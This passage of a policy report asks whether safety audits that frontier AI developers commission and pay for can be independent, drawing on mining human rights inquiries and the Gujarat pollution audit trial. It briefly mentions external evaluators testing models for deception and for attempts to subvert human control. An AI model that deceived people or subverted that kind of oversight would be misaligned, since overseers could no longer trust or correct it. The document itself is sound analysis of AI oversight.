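# Can audits paid for by AI developers be independent? Lessons from corporate human rights assessments

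## What these assessments and audits are

A company-commissioned assessment is a study of a company by outsiders whom the company invites and usually pays. Mining companies and technology platforms have used such studies for about two decades to learn, and to show others, how their business affects people's human rights. In 2026, frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability, began arranging similar checks on safety. In September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will pay for this. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

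Can a check be independent if the party being examined arranges and pays for it? This question is much older than AI, and the human rights field has been trying to answer it for longer than the AI field has.

Companies hire outside assessors because they rarely employ people who know human rights law and fieldwork. AI developers have a further reason, which Anthropic gave in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026): some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so the company shows it to a few outsiders and lets them report their conclusions. Where no law compels disclosure, assessors need the company's permission to get access.

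### Human rights impact assessments

The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out what companies should do about harm to people's rights. Their central requirement is "human rights due diligence". According to Wielga's 2016 teaching note, *Human Rights Impact Assessment*, this means that a company should assess its actual and potential effects on human rights, act on the findings, track how well its response works and tell others what it has done. It should keep doing so, because the risks change with the business and its surroundings. "Risk" here means risk to rights-holders, the people whose rights the company's activities may affect, rather than risk to the company, which is the usual concern of corporate risk management.

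A human rights impact assessment is one way to carry out the first part of that duty. The Principles do not use the term, and no single method is generally accepted, but most assessments go through similar stages. The terms of reference come first and set the questions, methods, budget, deadline and outputs. The company then chooses an assessor, sometimes through a committee or panel. The assessor reads company and public documents and studies the setting, which can include land claims, recent armed conflict and the strength of trade unions, because the same operation would have very different effects in Myanmar and in Sweden.

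The assessor then does fieldwork, mostly interviews with staff, officials and rights-holders. Some assessors rely on local leaders to describe how people live, while others insist on hearing from the people themselves. The assessor uses this material to draft a report on which rights are at stake, whose they are and how badly the business affects them. If a mine pollutes a river, for example, the assessor might list the right to health of the people who use the water downstream. The assessor also recommends changes. The company often comments on the draft before the assessor finishes the report, and afterwards it may publish a response and report on progress.

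Wielga regards bias as a "fundamental and critical problem" for this work, and not only because of the fee. Consultants who assess a company's effects on soil or water can rely on measurements, but human rights assessors have to make more judgements for which there is no agreed procedure. This makes bias easier to introduce and harder to detect. Assessments by campaign groups and communities are also accused of bias, in their case against companies, which have frequently dismissed them as baseless attacks.

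### Seven company-commissioned inquiries in mining

*Company-commissioned independent inquiries in the mining sector* (Kemp, Owen and Johnston, 2018) is the most useful comparison of such exercises for this report. The three University of Queensland researchers compared seven inquiries that mining companies had set up over about ten years. In each case, the company created a temporary body and formally withdrew from running it. Only one, at Goldcorp's Marlin mine in Guatemala, was a human rights assessment. According to Wielga, even that was not a full impact assessment, because the mine's disputes with the community limited the assessors' contact with rights-holders. Some of the other six reviewed a company's dealings with communities, a remedy scheme or the practice of seeking community consent, while others established facts about a dispute or gave continuing advice.

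| Years | Company and site | What prompted it | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | Cerrejón Coal, Colombia | Complaint over the attempted depopulation of a township | Four-person panel, with consultants in the field |
| 2007–09 | Newmont, mines in several countries | Shareholder resolution after conflicts with communities | Study directors and site teams, with an advisory panel |
| 2008–10 | Goldcorp, Marlin mine, Guatemala | Protests and pressure from ethical investors | The consultancy On Common Ground |
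| 2015–16 | Barrick Gold, Porgera mine, Papua New Guinea | UN human rights office's call for a review of a remedy scheme for survivors of sexual violence | The firm Enodo Rights |
| 2015–16 | Newmont, Yanacocha mine, Peru | Allegations of abuses in a land dispute with a family | Fact-finding mission set up by the non-profit RESOLVE |
| 2016–17 | Newmont, Merian mine, Suriname | No outside trigger; a wish to learn about obtaining community consent | Panel appointed by RESOLVE |
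| 2017–20 | Lydian, Amulsar mine, Armenia | Opposition from communities and campaign groups | Time-limited expert panel |

The researchers looked at each inquiry's aims, structure, approach to independence, handling of evidence, openness, contact with stakeholders and results. They did the same for seven inquiries that Australian governments had commissioned. They then proposed that the credibility of a company-commissioned inquiry depends on how far it is demonstrably independent, fair and balanced, engaged with stakeholders, transparent, and impactful.

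On independence, none of the seven inquiries had a fully transparent process for appointing its chair, panellists or study teams. Whether an inquiry is "fair and balanced" depends on its evidence, and particularly on whether readers can see how it weighed one account against another. Only the Marlin and Porgera reports explained this in any substance. Readers of several of the others in effect had to trust that the experts had assessed the information competently.

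All seven inquiries met stakeholders, but their time in the field varied widely. The Suriname panel visited for four days, while the Marlin assessors spent more than 180 days in Guatemala. Contact mostly stopped after the field visits. The researchers found no inquiry that openly invited submissions, which would have let people raise matters that interviewers had not thought to ask about. The inquiries did better on transparency. Every inquiry released its report and every company published a response, but not all inquiries published their terms of reference or meeting minutes. Each inquiry contributed to some change in company policy, but it was often difficult to tell what the company had agreed to do and who was accountable for it, and progress reports tended to count activities instead of outcomes.

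Kemp and colleagues call their work preliminary. It is a desk review based mainly on public documents and partly on their inside knowledge of several inquiries. They could not include the views of local communities or observe outcomes, so much of the evidence of impact is what the companies reported about themselves. The sample also probably makes the practice look better than it is, because all seven reports are public, whereas many companies, according to Wielga, keep their assessments entirely confidential. Newmont commissioned three of the seven, and Kemp and colleagues thank a Newmont employee in the acknowledgements for supporting their efforts to win research funds. The university paid for the paper itself, and they disclose the tie, but it is a small example of what they were studying. These limitations do little to weaken the five tests, which are standards for judging an inquiry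 and do not depend on how these seven performed.

### Who checks frontier AI from outside

Non-profit evaluators do much of this work. The best known is METR, which by October 2026 had a team with what Anthropic calls employee-like access to the company. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

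Large commercial firms are newer to the field. Accenture will test models and their safeguards through Faculty, its specialist AI business. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These bodies have tested models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits them with finding safety problems that developers then dealt with. An international network of ten such institutes has published three joint testing exercises.

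For most of its short history, third-party evaluation has meant testing models. The evaluator sends the model tasks or questions through an external interface, usually shortly before release, and scores the responses. The results may show, for example, whether the model can help with a cyberattack or tends to deceive its users, but they show little about how the developer behaves. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, that assessments were one-off, and that few covered safeguards, governance or safety culture.

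Embedded assessments are meant to fill that gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines them as assessments in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically on its premises. METR carried out the first at Anthropic in March 2026. The current pilots at OpenAI are small. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control.

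### Evaluation and audit

People in the field use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely, so anyone who commissions one should find out which is on offer. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. They define verification as checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An assessment, in their terms, may involve either or both. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims by a qualified party. It gives others assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A frontier AI audit applies this to a developer's safety and security, and requires deep access to non-public information.

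In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report which argued, among other things, that there was very low catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined that argument rather than testing the models, with the help of material that Anthropic had not made public. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A benchmark score could not have produced this finding, which is about the company's argument and leaves open whether the risk was in fact low.

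An audit also needs standards to audit against, and those for AI are still underdeveloped. Anthropic says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist. However, they counted an earlier METR review among the first examples at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. Human rights impact assessments examine a company's conduct, as audits do, but they too lack a settled method that would let a reader compare one assessor's work with another's.

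### What independence means

An assessor is independent in fact if it chose its methods, weighed the evidence and reported its findings as it would have done had the client had no stake in the result. It is independent in appearance if outsiders, who cannot observe that work, have good reason to believe it was done this way. Kemp and colleagues found that inquiries varied considerably in how independent they actually were. They also identified arrangements likely to cause scepticism however the inquiry was conducted, such as letting the company release funds at its own discretion, select the personnel alone, or be the only party to comment on a draft. At the Marlin mine, the assessors reported that Goldcorp had no say over their findings, while campaign groups objected to a Goldcorp executive sitting on the steering committee. The assessors and the campaign groups may both have been right.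 An inquiry needs both kinds of independence, because outsiders can make little use of honest findings they have reason to doubt, and they will be misled if they trust findings that were shaped to suit the client.

Definitions of independence in the AI field differ in emphasis. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) starts with conduct. Evaluators must be able to exercise their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their infrastructure. They also need the means to run and repeat tests, and institutions that last long enough to keep doing so. Other definitions list ties that an outsider could check. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and warns against financial and operational dependence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding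 Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for full editorial control and rules out ownership by a developer, other significant business with it and any payment that depends on the findings. It does not rule out payment by the developer as such.

Payment is only one way to influence an assessor. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), who themselves work for evaluation bodies, argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. It helps to separate four channels of influence, because a remedy for one may not affect the others.

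Money can influence auditors through the fee and the hope of another contract. Whoever sets the questions and the deadline can also keep a subject out of the report before it is written, without editing its text. Access matters even when no fee is paid, because an evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model has a reason to be careful about what it says about the current one. There is already some disagreement about how much access the new arrangements provide. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

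This kind of dependence can also arise when no developer is involved. Adan and colleagues found that Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 joint test of AI agents by government institutes, but there is no record that they ran any of the models. Across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but ran them on infrastructure that others controlled were at most partly independent. This result is weaker than it sounds because the paper defines independence as including not relying on a supplier who can withdraw support. Still, it is a reason not to treat the absence of a fee as proof of independence.

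The fourth channel, publication, covers who may see a draft, who may request changes or redactions, and who decides whether the report is published. At Porgera, Barrick Gold paid the whole fee before it saw any findings, so it could not threaten to withhold payment. But it was the only party that could comment on the draft conclusions.

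## Choosing and paying the assessor

Paying the whole fee in advance, as Barrick Gold did at Porgera, prevents the client from threatening to withhold payment. But the client has usually chosen the assessor and can choose a different one next time, and both choices can still bias the assessment.

An AI developer can in effect choose an audit's conclusion by choosing the assessor, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose that five competent assessors would each report exactly what they think of the developer's safeguards, and that two of them would call the safeguards inadequate. A developer that knows their earlier work can hire one of the other three. An inspection of that assessor's conduct would find nothing wrong, because the report would be honest.

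Once an assessor has the job, the main pressure comes from the hope of another contract. Some assessors will knowingly soften a finding, while others may gradually adopt the client's view. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite psychological work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. They also cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared the credit ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Other explanations are possible because the agencies weren't randomly assigned, but at least both were rating the same companies.

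### What candour can cost: an illustration

The figures in this example are invented. A consultancy has found a serious problem at a client. It believes a candid report would add 30 percentage points to the risk of losing $5 million in future work, so the expected cost of candour is 0.30 × $5 million, or $1.5 million. If it files a false report and is exposed, it will lose $10 million in penalties and other business. A candid report is less expensive than a false one once the chance of exposure exceeds 15%, because 0.15 × $10 million is also $1.5 million.

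More generally, the break-even chance of exposure is

p = (r × V) / D

where r is the added risk of losing the client, V is the value of the client's future work and D is the cost of exposure. If the future work were worth $20 million, p would be 60%. If the client had no say over who got the next contract, r would be close to zero and even a small chance of exposure would be enough.

Real assessors do not decide purely by this calculation, and many stay honest even when it loses them money. The formula is still useful for sorting reforms by what they change. Having someone other than the client award the next contract lowers r, having someone repeat part of the work raises the chance of exposure, and penalties raise D. The formula also suggests that outright lies are easier to deter than softened conclusions. A softened conclusion is very hard to expose if outsiders cannot see the evidence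 behind it, and the assessor can always call it a matter of judgement.

### What consultants in mining describe

*The commercial determinants of social impact assessment in the global mining industry* (Bainton and Kung, 2026) follows the commercial process from the first contract to the use of the report. A social impact assessment is a study of how a project affects the people around it, and it covers more than human rights. Regulators and lenders often require one before a mine goes ahead, but the mining company usually commissions it from consultants and pays for it.

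The two researchers, both at the Australian National University, read 30 published assessments to work out what to ask. They then interviewed about 45 experienced practitioners, roughly four-fifths of whom worked as consultants or in mining companies' social teams. In 2023 they presented interim results to a workshop of about 20 people at a professional conference. They divide the process into four phases.

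The first stage is commissioning, when the company writes the terms of reference. Interviewees said that when the company mainly wants a permit, the terms are generic and the finished report goes unused. The drafter is often a fairly junior officer at the mine who has little training in social science and more urgent problems to deal with. The budget often determines the scope, and one practitioner called the figure a "thumb suck", meaning a guess. General managers who had been through an angry dispute with a community were more willing to pay for a thorough study. Bainton and Kung point out that this makes harm to communities a precondition for better assessment.

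Consultancies compete for the work by writing unpaid proposals, so large firms tend to give the task to junior staff, who copy from old ones. The client often keeps its budget secret, and one consultant described guessing the price that would win and designing the study to match it. Firms bring the price down by understating the time needed, replacing in-depth research with quick surveys and assigning the cheapest people who can do the job. Some companies choose a famous firm even if it earned its reputation in engineering. Some very experienced practitioners have been "blacklisted" because companies saw them as too critical.

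Blacklisting is a clear case of selection bias. Bainton and Kung do not say how common it is, and people who lose a contract cannot always know why. But even rare blacklisting can affect other consultants who hear about it. Consultants also face pressure inside their own firms. One interviewee who wanted to argue for better methods received an email from a senior manager saying "Just do your job." The interviewee dropped the matter because their family were immigrants who might have had to leave the country if the interviewee lost the job.

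During the assessment, the senior people named in the proposal are rarely in the field. The company may declare some places or people off-limits. When the draft is ready, consultants sometimes hide findings that could endanger future contracts, and the client's managers "soften the language". The recommendations are usually written last and in a hurry.

In the final phase, the company receives the report and may act on it. A few companies reject or suppress it. More often, the report goes to a team at the mine that did not help commission it and has no time to read its several hundred pages. Regulators also first see the work at this stage, after the company and the consultant have settled nearly everything in private.

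According to Bainton and Kung, these phases reinforce one another. A poor study makes it harder for a company's social team to justify spending more on the next one. Companies need consultants for expertise and legitimacy, and consultants need companies for contracts, so neither has much reason to change the arrangement. Regulators with few social scientists accept weak reports, so companies and consultants don't have to produce better ones. The usual reforms include certifying practitioners, adopting ethics rules, writing better terms of reference and funding regulators properly. Bainton and Kung think these would make the system work better without changing its rules, because the company would still commission the work and the consultant would still depend on the company. They support the reforms as "necessary but insufficient", and add that each call for better assessment creates more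 business for consultants. They would prefer affected communities to share in governing a mine's effects, although they concede that even a community-led study needs a regulator to give it force.

The interviews are good evidence of how the pressure works. Most of the people interviewed earn their living in this system, so their admissions carry some weight. The interviews are much weaker evidence of how often the pressure changes a finding, because the paper gives no counts and has no comparison group of assessments that someone else paid for. Much of the work the interviewees describe is shallow rather than slanted towards the client, and some of these problems could have other causes, such as the shortage of social scientists in companies and regulators. So the claim that the conflict of interest would survive better standards rests more on reasoning about incentives than on a measured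 failure of reform.

The mining company Rio Tinto provided seed money for the paper's research through a partnership with the University of Queensland, yet the paper severely criticizes the industry's practice. Academics with a research grant are in a different position from a consultancy that needs next year's contract, which suggests that independence depends on more than the source of the money.

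### The case for commissioned inquiries

Defenders of company-paid inquiries compare them with what would happen otherwise. Kemp and colleagues note that companies have mostly set up these inquiries where grievances are old and acute, state institutions are weak and the imbalance of power is large. In such places, the realistic alternative may be an internal review that nobody outside the company sees, or no review at all. Internal reviews are also likely to miss human rights problems, because companies do not routinely train staff at mines to recognise them and these staff can be reluctant to raise them with senior management.

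Another argument for letting companies commission assessments is that a company that has asked for an inquiry has at least some reason to open its files. By contrast, when affected people complain to the ombudsman of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's private-sector lender, about a project it finances, the company can refuse to take part. Companies that do take part tend to become defensive. After the Cerrejón review in Colombia, the company changed its social policies and completed a financial agreement with two communities. Some campaign groups praised the company and its owners for their public accountability, though a later study found community members who doubted that the review had been independent.

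Commissioned inquiries have real benefits that an assessor who refuses all company money would have to forgo. But nobody has tested what would have happened without the inquiries. Kemp and colleagues suggest that commissioned inquiries may help companies avoid "more punitive processes". A critic would object that a company could therefore choose a friendly inquiry to head off a hostile one. Kemp and colleagues also insist that an inquiry cannot make up for a failure to take care from the start.

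The two camps are partly answering different questions. Someone deciding whether to hold a particular inquiry next year has to compare it with the available alternatives, and a flawed inquiry may well be the best option. Bainton and Kung are asking whether the system of companies commissioning such work should continue. Someone could consistently accept the single inquiry and still want to replace the system.

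### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing how auditors are chosen and paid changes what they report comes from a study in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms to do these audits. The scheme already had the kinds of safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

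The system in which plants paid for their own audits worked badly. Duflo and colleagues found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

With the state pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

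1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The paper calls these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

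Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of reported readings fell just below it. Duflo and colleagues report in a summary of the research that auditors found 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about violations. Emissions fell by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists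 belong. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, accounted for most of the reduction.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, they found that the same firm reported more truthfully where the plant had neither chosen nor paid it. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This supports Bainton and Kung's view that the arrangement matters more than the character of the people in it.

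Reputation was at best a partial check on auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, found that some client-paid auditors in Gujarat did good work. They suspect that these firms survived by using their good reputation to benefit selected clients, whose plants incurred fewer costly penalties from the regulator. The better auditors also seemed to earn more, though the estimates are imprecise. If that is right, a market can support a few honest auditors even while most of its audit reports are unreliable.

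#### Why the trial cannot isolate payment

The trial tested all the changes together. Plants in the new system no longer chose or paid their auditor, the fee went up, and someone began checking the readings. The researchers say they cannot separate the effects of these changes, although non-experimental evidence suggests that the second-year bonus helped in its own right.

They also argue that each part depends on the others. Without checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Back-checks would be weak if plants could still choose their auditors, because those known for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking readings.

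The higher fee is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing it, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. If there had been no risk of getting caught, an auditor interested only in profit would, on average, have earned more by taking the higher fee and inventing the readings.

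Since 2015, according to J-PAL, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across Gujarat, leaving neither the plants nor officials any discretion. The plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price they can't negotiate. The measured results come from the earlier trial, not from this system.

The Gujarat audits differed from most AI audits in two ways. First, pollution has a true value, which a second team could measure ten days later to check the auditor's reading. Someone can likewise rerun a test of whether a model can write a working cyberattack, but a judgement that a developer's safety case is adequate can't be checked against a true value. Second, the law required the Gujarat plants to submit audits, on penalty of closure, although about 30% of the plants in the trial still submitted nothing in a given year. A developer that volunteers for an audit can decline an assessor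 it does not like. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other sectors.

### Porgera and Tragadero Grande

Two of the mining inquiries tried to protect the assessor in different ways. One was the Porgera review of Barrick's remedy scheme for survivors of sexual violence. The other was Newmont's inquiry at Yanacocha into its dispute with a family over land known as Tragadero Grande. The terms below are from Kemp and colleagues.

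| | Porgera | Tragadero Grande |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Several organisations received invitations to bid; Enodo Rights won on unpublished criteria | The non-profit RESOLVE appointed a director, who consulted stakeholders and then appointed the team |
| Payment | Barrick paid Enodo Rights in full before seeing any findings | Newmont paid RESOLVE in scheduled instalments and had no payment arrangement with the team |
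| Oversight | Three unpaid outsiders, two of them from campaign groups and other NGOs | A four-person advisory group, appointed by the director |
| Comments on the draft | Barrick only | Newmont and the family |
| Result | Largely supportive of Barrick's scheme | Less clarity about the allegations than Newmont had hoped for |

The Porgera terms protected the assessor's fee for that one job, but the assessor could still hope for later work from Barrick or from other mining companies that would read the report. NGOs strongly criticised the assessment as insufficiently independent, even though NGO representatives sat on the committee. The scheme may have deserved its favourable result, so the result does not prove the critics right. But outsiders most need a reason to believe findings when they are favourable, and prepayment did not give these critics that reason.

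The Tragadero Grande inquiry went further, because Newmont neither picked the investigators nor paid them directly. RESOLVE appointed them, with funding from Newmont. A RESOLVE board member who had been a Newmont executive took leave from the board during the inquiry. However, Newmont soon commissioned RESOLVE again, to appoint the panel for the Merian mine in Suriname, and RESOLVE's own president chaired that panel. The prospect of repeat business therefore remained, but for RESOLVE rather than the investigators. There is no evidence that this affected the findings in Peru, and the fact that the findings disappointed Newmont is mild evidence that it did not. However, Kemp and colleagues wrote an earlier version of their comparison for a meeting of a group that RESOLVE convenes.

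Bainton and Kung's objection applies to both inquiries, because the company still decided to hold each one and commissioned it. A company could combine the two methods by paying an intermediary in full at the start, letting it choose the team, and agreeing not to hire the intermediary or the team again for some years. Neither inquiry included all three steps.

### How AI evaluators are paid

AI evaluators differ on whether to take developers' money. METR gets most of its income from donations and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It does use significant amounts of free tokens (the units by which developers charge for model use) for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

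In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, arguing that a working profession has to pay its members. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also doesn't let staff work on evaluations of a developer in which they have a financial interest.

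According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, and never makes payment depend on results. Compensation can be money or credits for using its models. By that definition, the free tokens METR receives are payment, even though METR distinguishes them from funding. The distinction has some merit, since tokens cannot pay salaries. But losing the tokens would disrupt an evaluator that has built its research around them, and readers can better judge how much that matters if they know roughly what the tokens are worth.

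Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the closest to an ordinary audit, in that the developer chose a commercial firm and pays it. A rule against outcome-based fees does not guarantee independence in this or any other arrangement because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings.

One suggestion is that audit firms should not depend heavily on any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but there are so few frontier developers that a specialist could hardly comply. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from five developers would get 20% from each. Large consulting firms would meet the limit easily, but they have other services to sell to the same client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that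 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and overlooked signs of fraud. A revenue limit therefore needs to be combined with a limit on selling other services to the audited company.

Disclosing funding late can also do damage. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had funded the work and could see a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI made the funding public only in December, around the time that OpenAI announced a striking score on the benchmark for its o3 model. Epoch AI later said that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Many of the contributors and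 early readers would have wanted to know about the funding before they wrote problems or judged the benchmark, though the late disclosure does not show that the score was wrong.

#### Dependence on access

Non-profits such as METR depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its systems and information, which is probably a more important problem for them than money. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part voluntarily and have considerable power over the terms.

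In the formula above, V would then be the value of continued access instead of future fees. That value can be large, because donors support an evaluator partly for its ability to see things that others cannot, and its staff may have joined for the same reason. Government institutes have the same problem wherever developers give them access voluntarily. Refusing fees does not solve this problem, and may make an evaluator more anxious about losing access if access is the main thing it offers donors.

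There is little evidence on how much an assessor's findings change when the developer chooses and pays the assessor. METR criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and still had a team with employee-like access there by October, so the criticism did not end the relationship. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one developer tolerated one critical review. Findings that an evaluator never wrote down would be more troubling, and no outsider would see them.

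A third party can fund an assessment in place of the developer, but only the developer can provide access to its unreleased models and internal records. The developer can commit in advance to giving the assessor access for a period that covers several models, and to explaining publicly if it ends the arrangement early. This would make it harder for the developer to quietly punish a critical report by withdrawing access.

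### Other sources of money

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the auditee, including pools run by regulators, industry-wide levies, and payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They recommend research into these alternatives but do not endorse a particular one, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. They ask for progress by the end of 2026. Under the Accenture arrangement, the developer still pays directly.

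Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. With spending of $19 billion to $100 billion a year, that comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare to the audit fees of large American corporations. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors, set the criteria for qualifying as one, and end each assessor's work with a company after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie model this arrangement on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of an association that more than 20 businessmen founded after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865.

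Such a pool would protect an assessor in a dispute with one developer, because that developer could no longer end the assessor's income. The protection would be weaker if a finding embarrassed all the contributors, for example by showing that a safety method they all rely on does not work. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own industry body, to convene the fund and provide the first money. Assessors might then worry about offending the industry instead of a single client. That risk would depend largely on who sits on the fund's board and whether contributors can leave after a year of critical findings.

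A compulsory levy on every developer above a certain size would remove their option of leaving. It would need either a binding industry-wide agreement or a law, and a law can also regulate auditors' independence in other ways. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for far more auditing than happens now. Public control of the money would not end accusations of bias. South Australia's government paid for a royal commission on nuclear power, but one NGO accused the commissioner of a pro-nuclear bias, and some NGOs accused the commission of favouring business because one of its consultants had links to the nuclear industry.

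Insurers have a more direct interest in accuracy, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues see them as natural employers of auditors for this reason. But an insurer's losses are not the same as the harm that people suffer. The insurer pays nothing for damage beyond a policy's limit, or for harm to people who have no practical way to sue, who are often the people that human rights assessments are about. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks may be global and systemic, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents, and that insurers will need clear liability laws before they have much reason to demand audits. Payment by insurers could be a useful supplement for ordinary product failures, but it seems a poor sole basis for auditing catastrophic risk.

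Of these options, a pool that also selects the assessor looks the most practical for voluntary audits today. Who selects the assessor matters at least as much as pooling the money. A common fund would leave most of the problem if each developer still chose its own assessor, whereas Gujarat's current rules let plants pay their auditors but not choose them. The trial does not prove that choice matters more than payment, but removing the developer's choice costs little, and no other reform stops a developer from choosing an assessor who will give the answer it wants.

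### The condition on payment and selection

An AI audit meets this condition if the developer cannot use its choice of assessor, its money or its control over future access to reward or punish assessors for their findings, and if outsiders can see this.

The clearest way to make an audit independent is for a body the developer does not control to choose the assessor, using published criteria, and to pay it. If the developer pays, it should commit the full fee before it sees any findings, and the fee should be large enough to cover the work. Once it has seen the findings, the developer should not be able to decide alone whether the assessor gets another contract or keeps its access. Before the findings appear, the assessor should publish the fee, any free credits, the share of its income that comes from the developer and any other business between them. Someone other than the assessor should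 repeat a random sample of the results that can be repeated.

A developer that insists on choosing its own assessor can still do part of this. It can name the other candidates it considered, explain its choice, and promise the fee and the access in advance. An audit on those terms may be honest and worth having, but it does not meet the condition, and readers should bear in mind that a different assessor might have reached a different conclusion.

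## Setting the scope

Even an assessor whom the client did not choose and cannot punish will normally answer only the questions in the terms of reference. Suppose a mining company polluted a river from 2012 to 2016 and then built a treatment plant. In 2018 it hires an honest assessor to find out whether its water management meets good industry practice, and the assessor correctly finds that it does. The answer might have been different if the company had asked about the health of people downstream, extended the review back to 2012, included the contractor that hauls its waste, or applied the human right to water instead of the industry's own standards. The company chose the question, the period, the parts of the business and the standard, and any one of those choices could have settled the result before the assessment began.

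This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Every study leaves something out, and budgets often determine the scope, as Bainton and Kung's interviewees described. The harder problem is telling a sensible limit from a convenient one. The assessments of a Guatemalan gold mine and of Facebook in Myanmar help with this because both assessors wrote down much of what they left out.

### The Marlin Mine assessment

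Marlin was a gold and silver mine in two largely Maya municipalities in western Guatemala, San Miguel Ixtahuacán and Sipacapa. In June 2005, the year the mine opened, Sipacapa rejected it almost unanimously in a local vote, according to *Case Study* (2023) by CNCA, a Canadian network that campaigns for corporate accountability. Guatemala's Constitutional Court later ruled that the vote was not binding. Goldcorp, a Canadian company, took over the mine in 2006.

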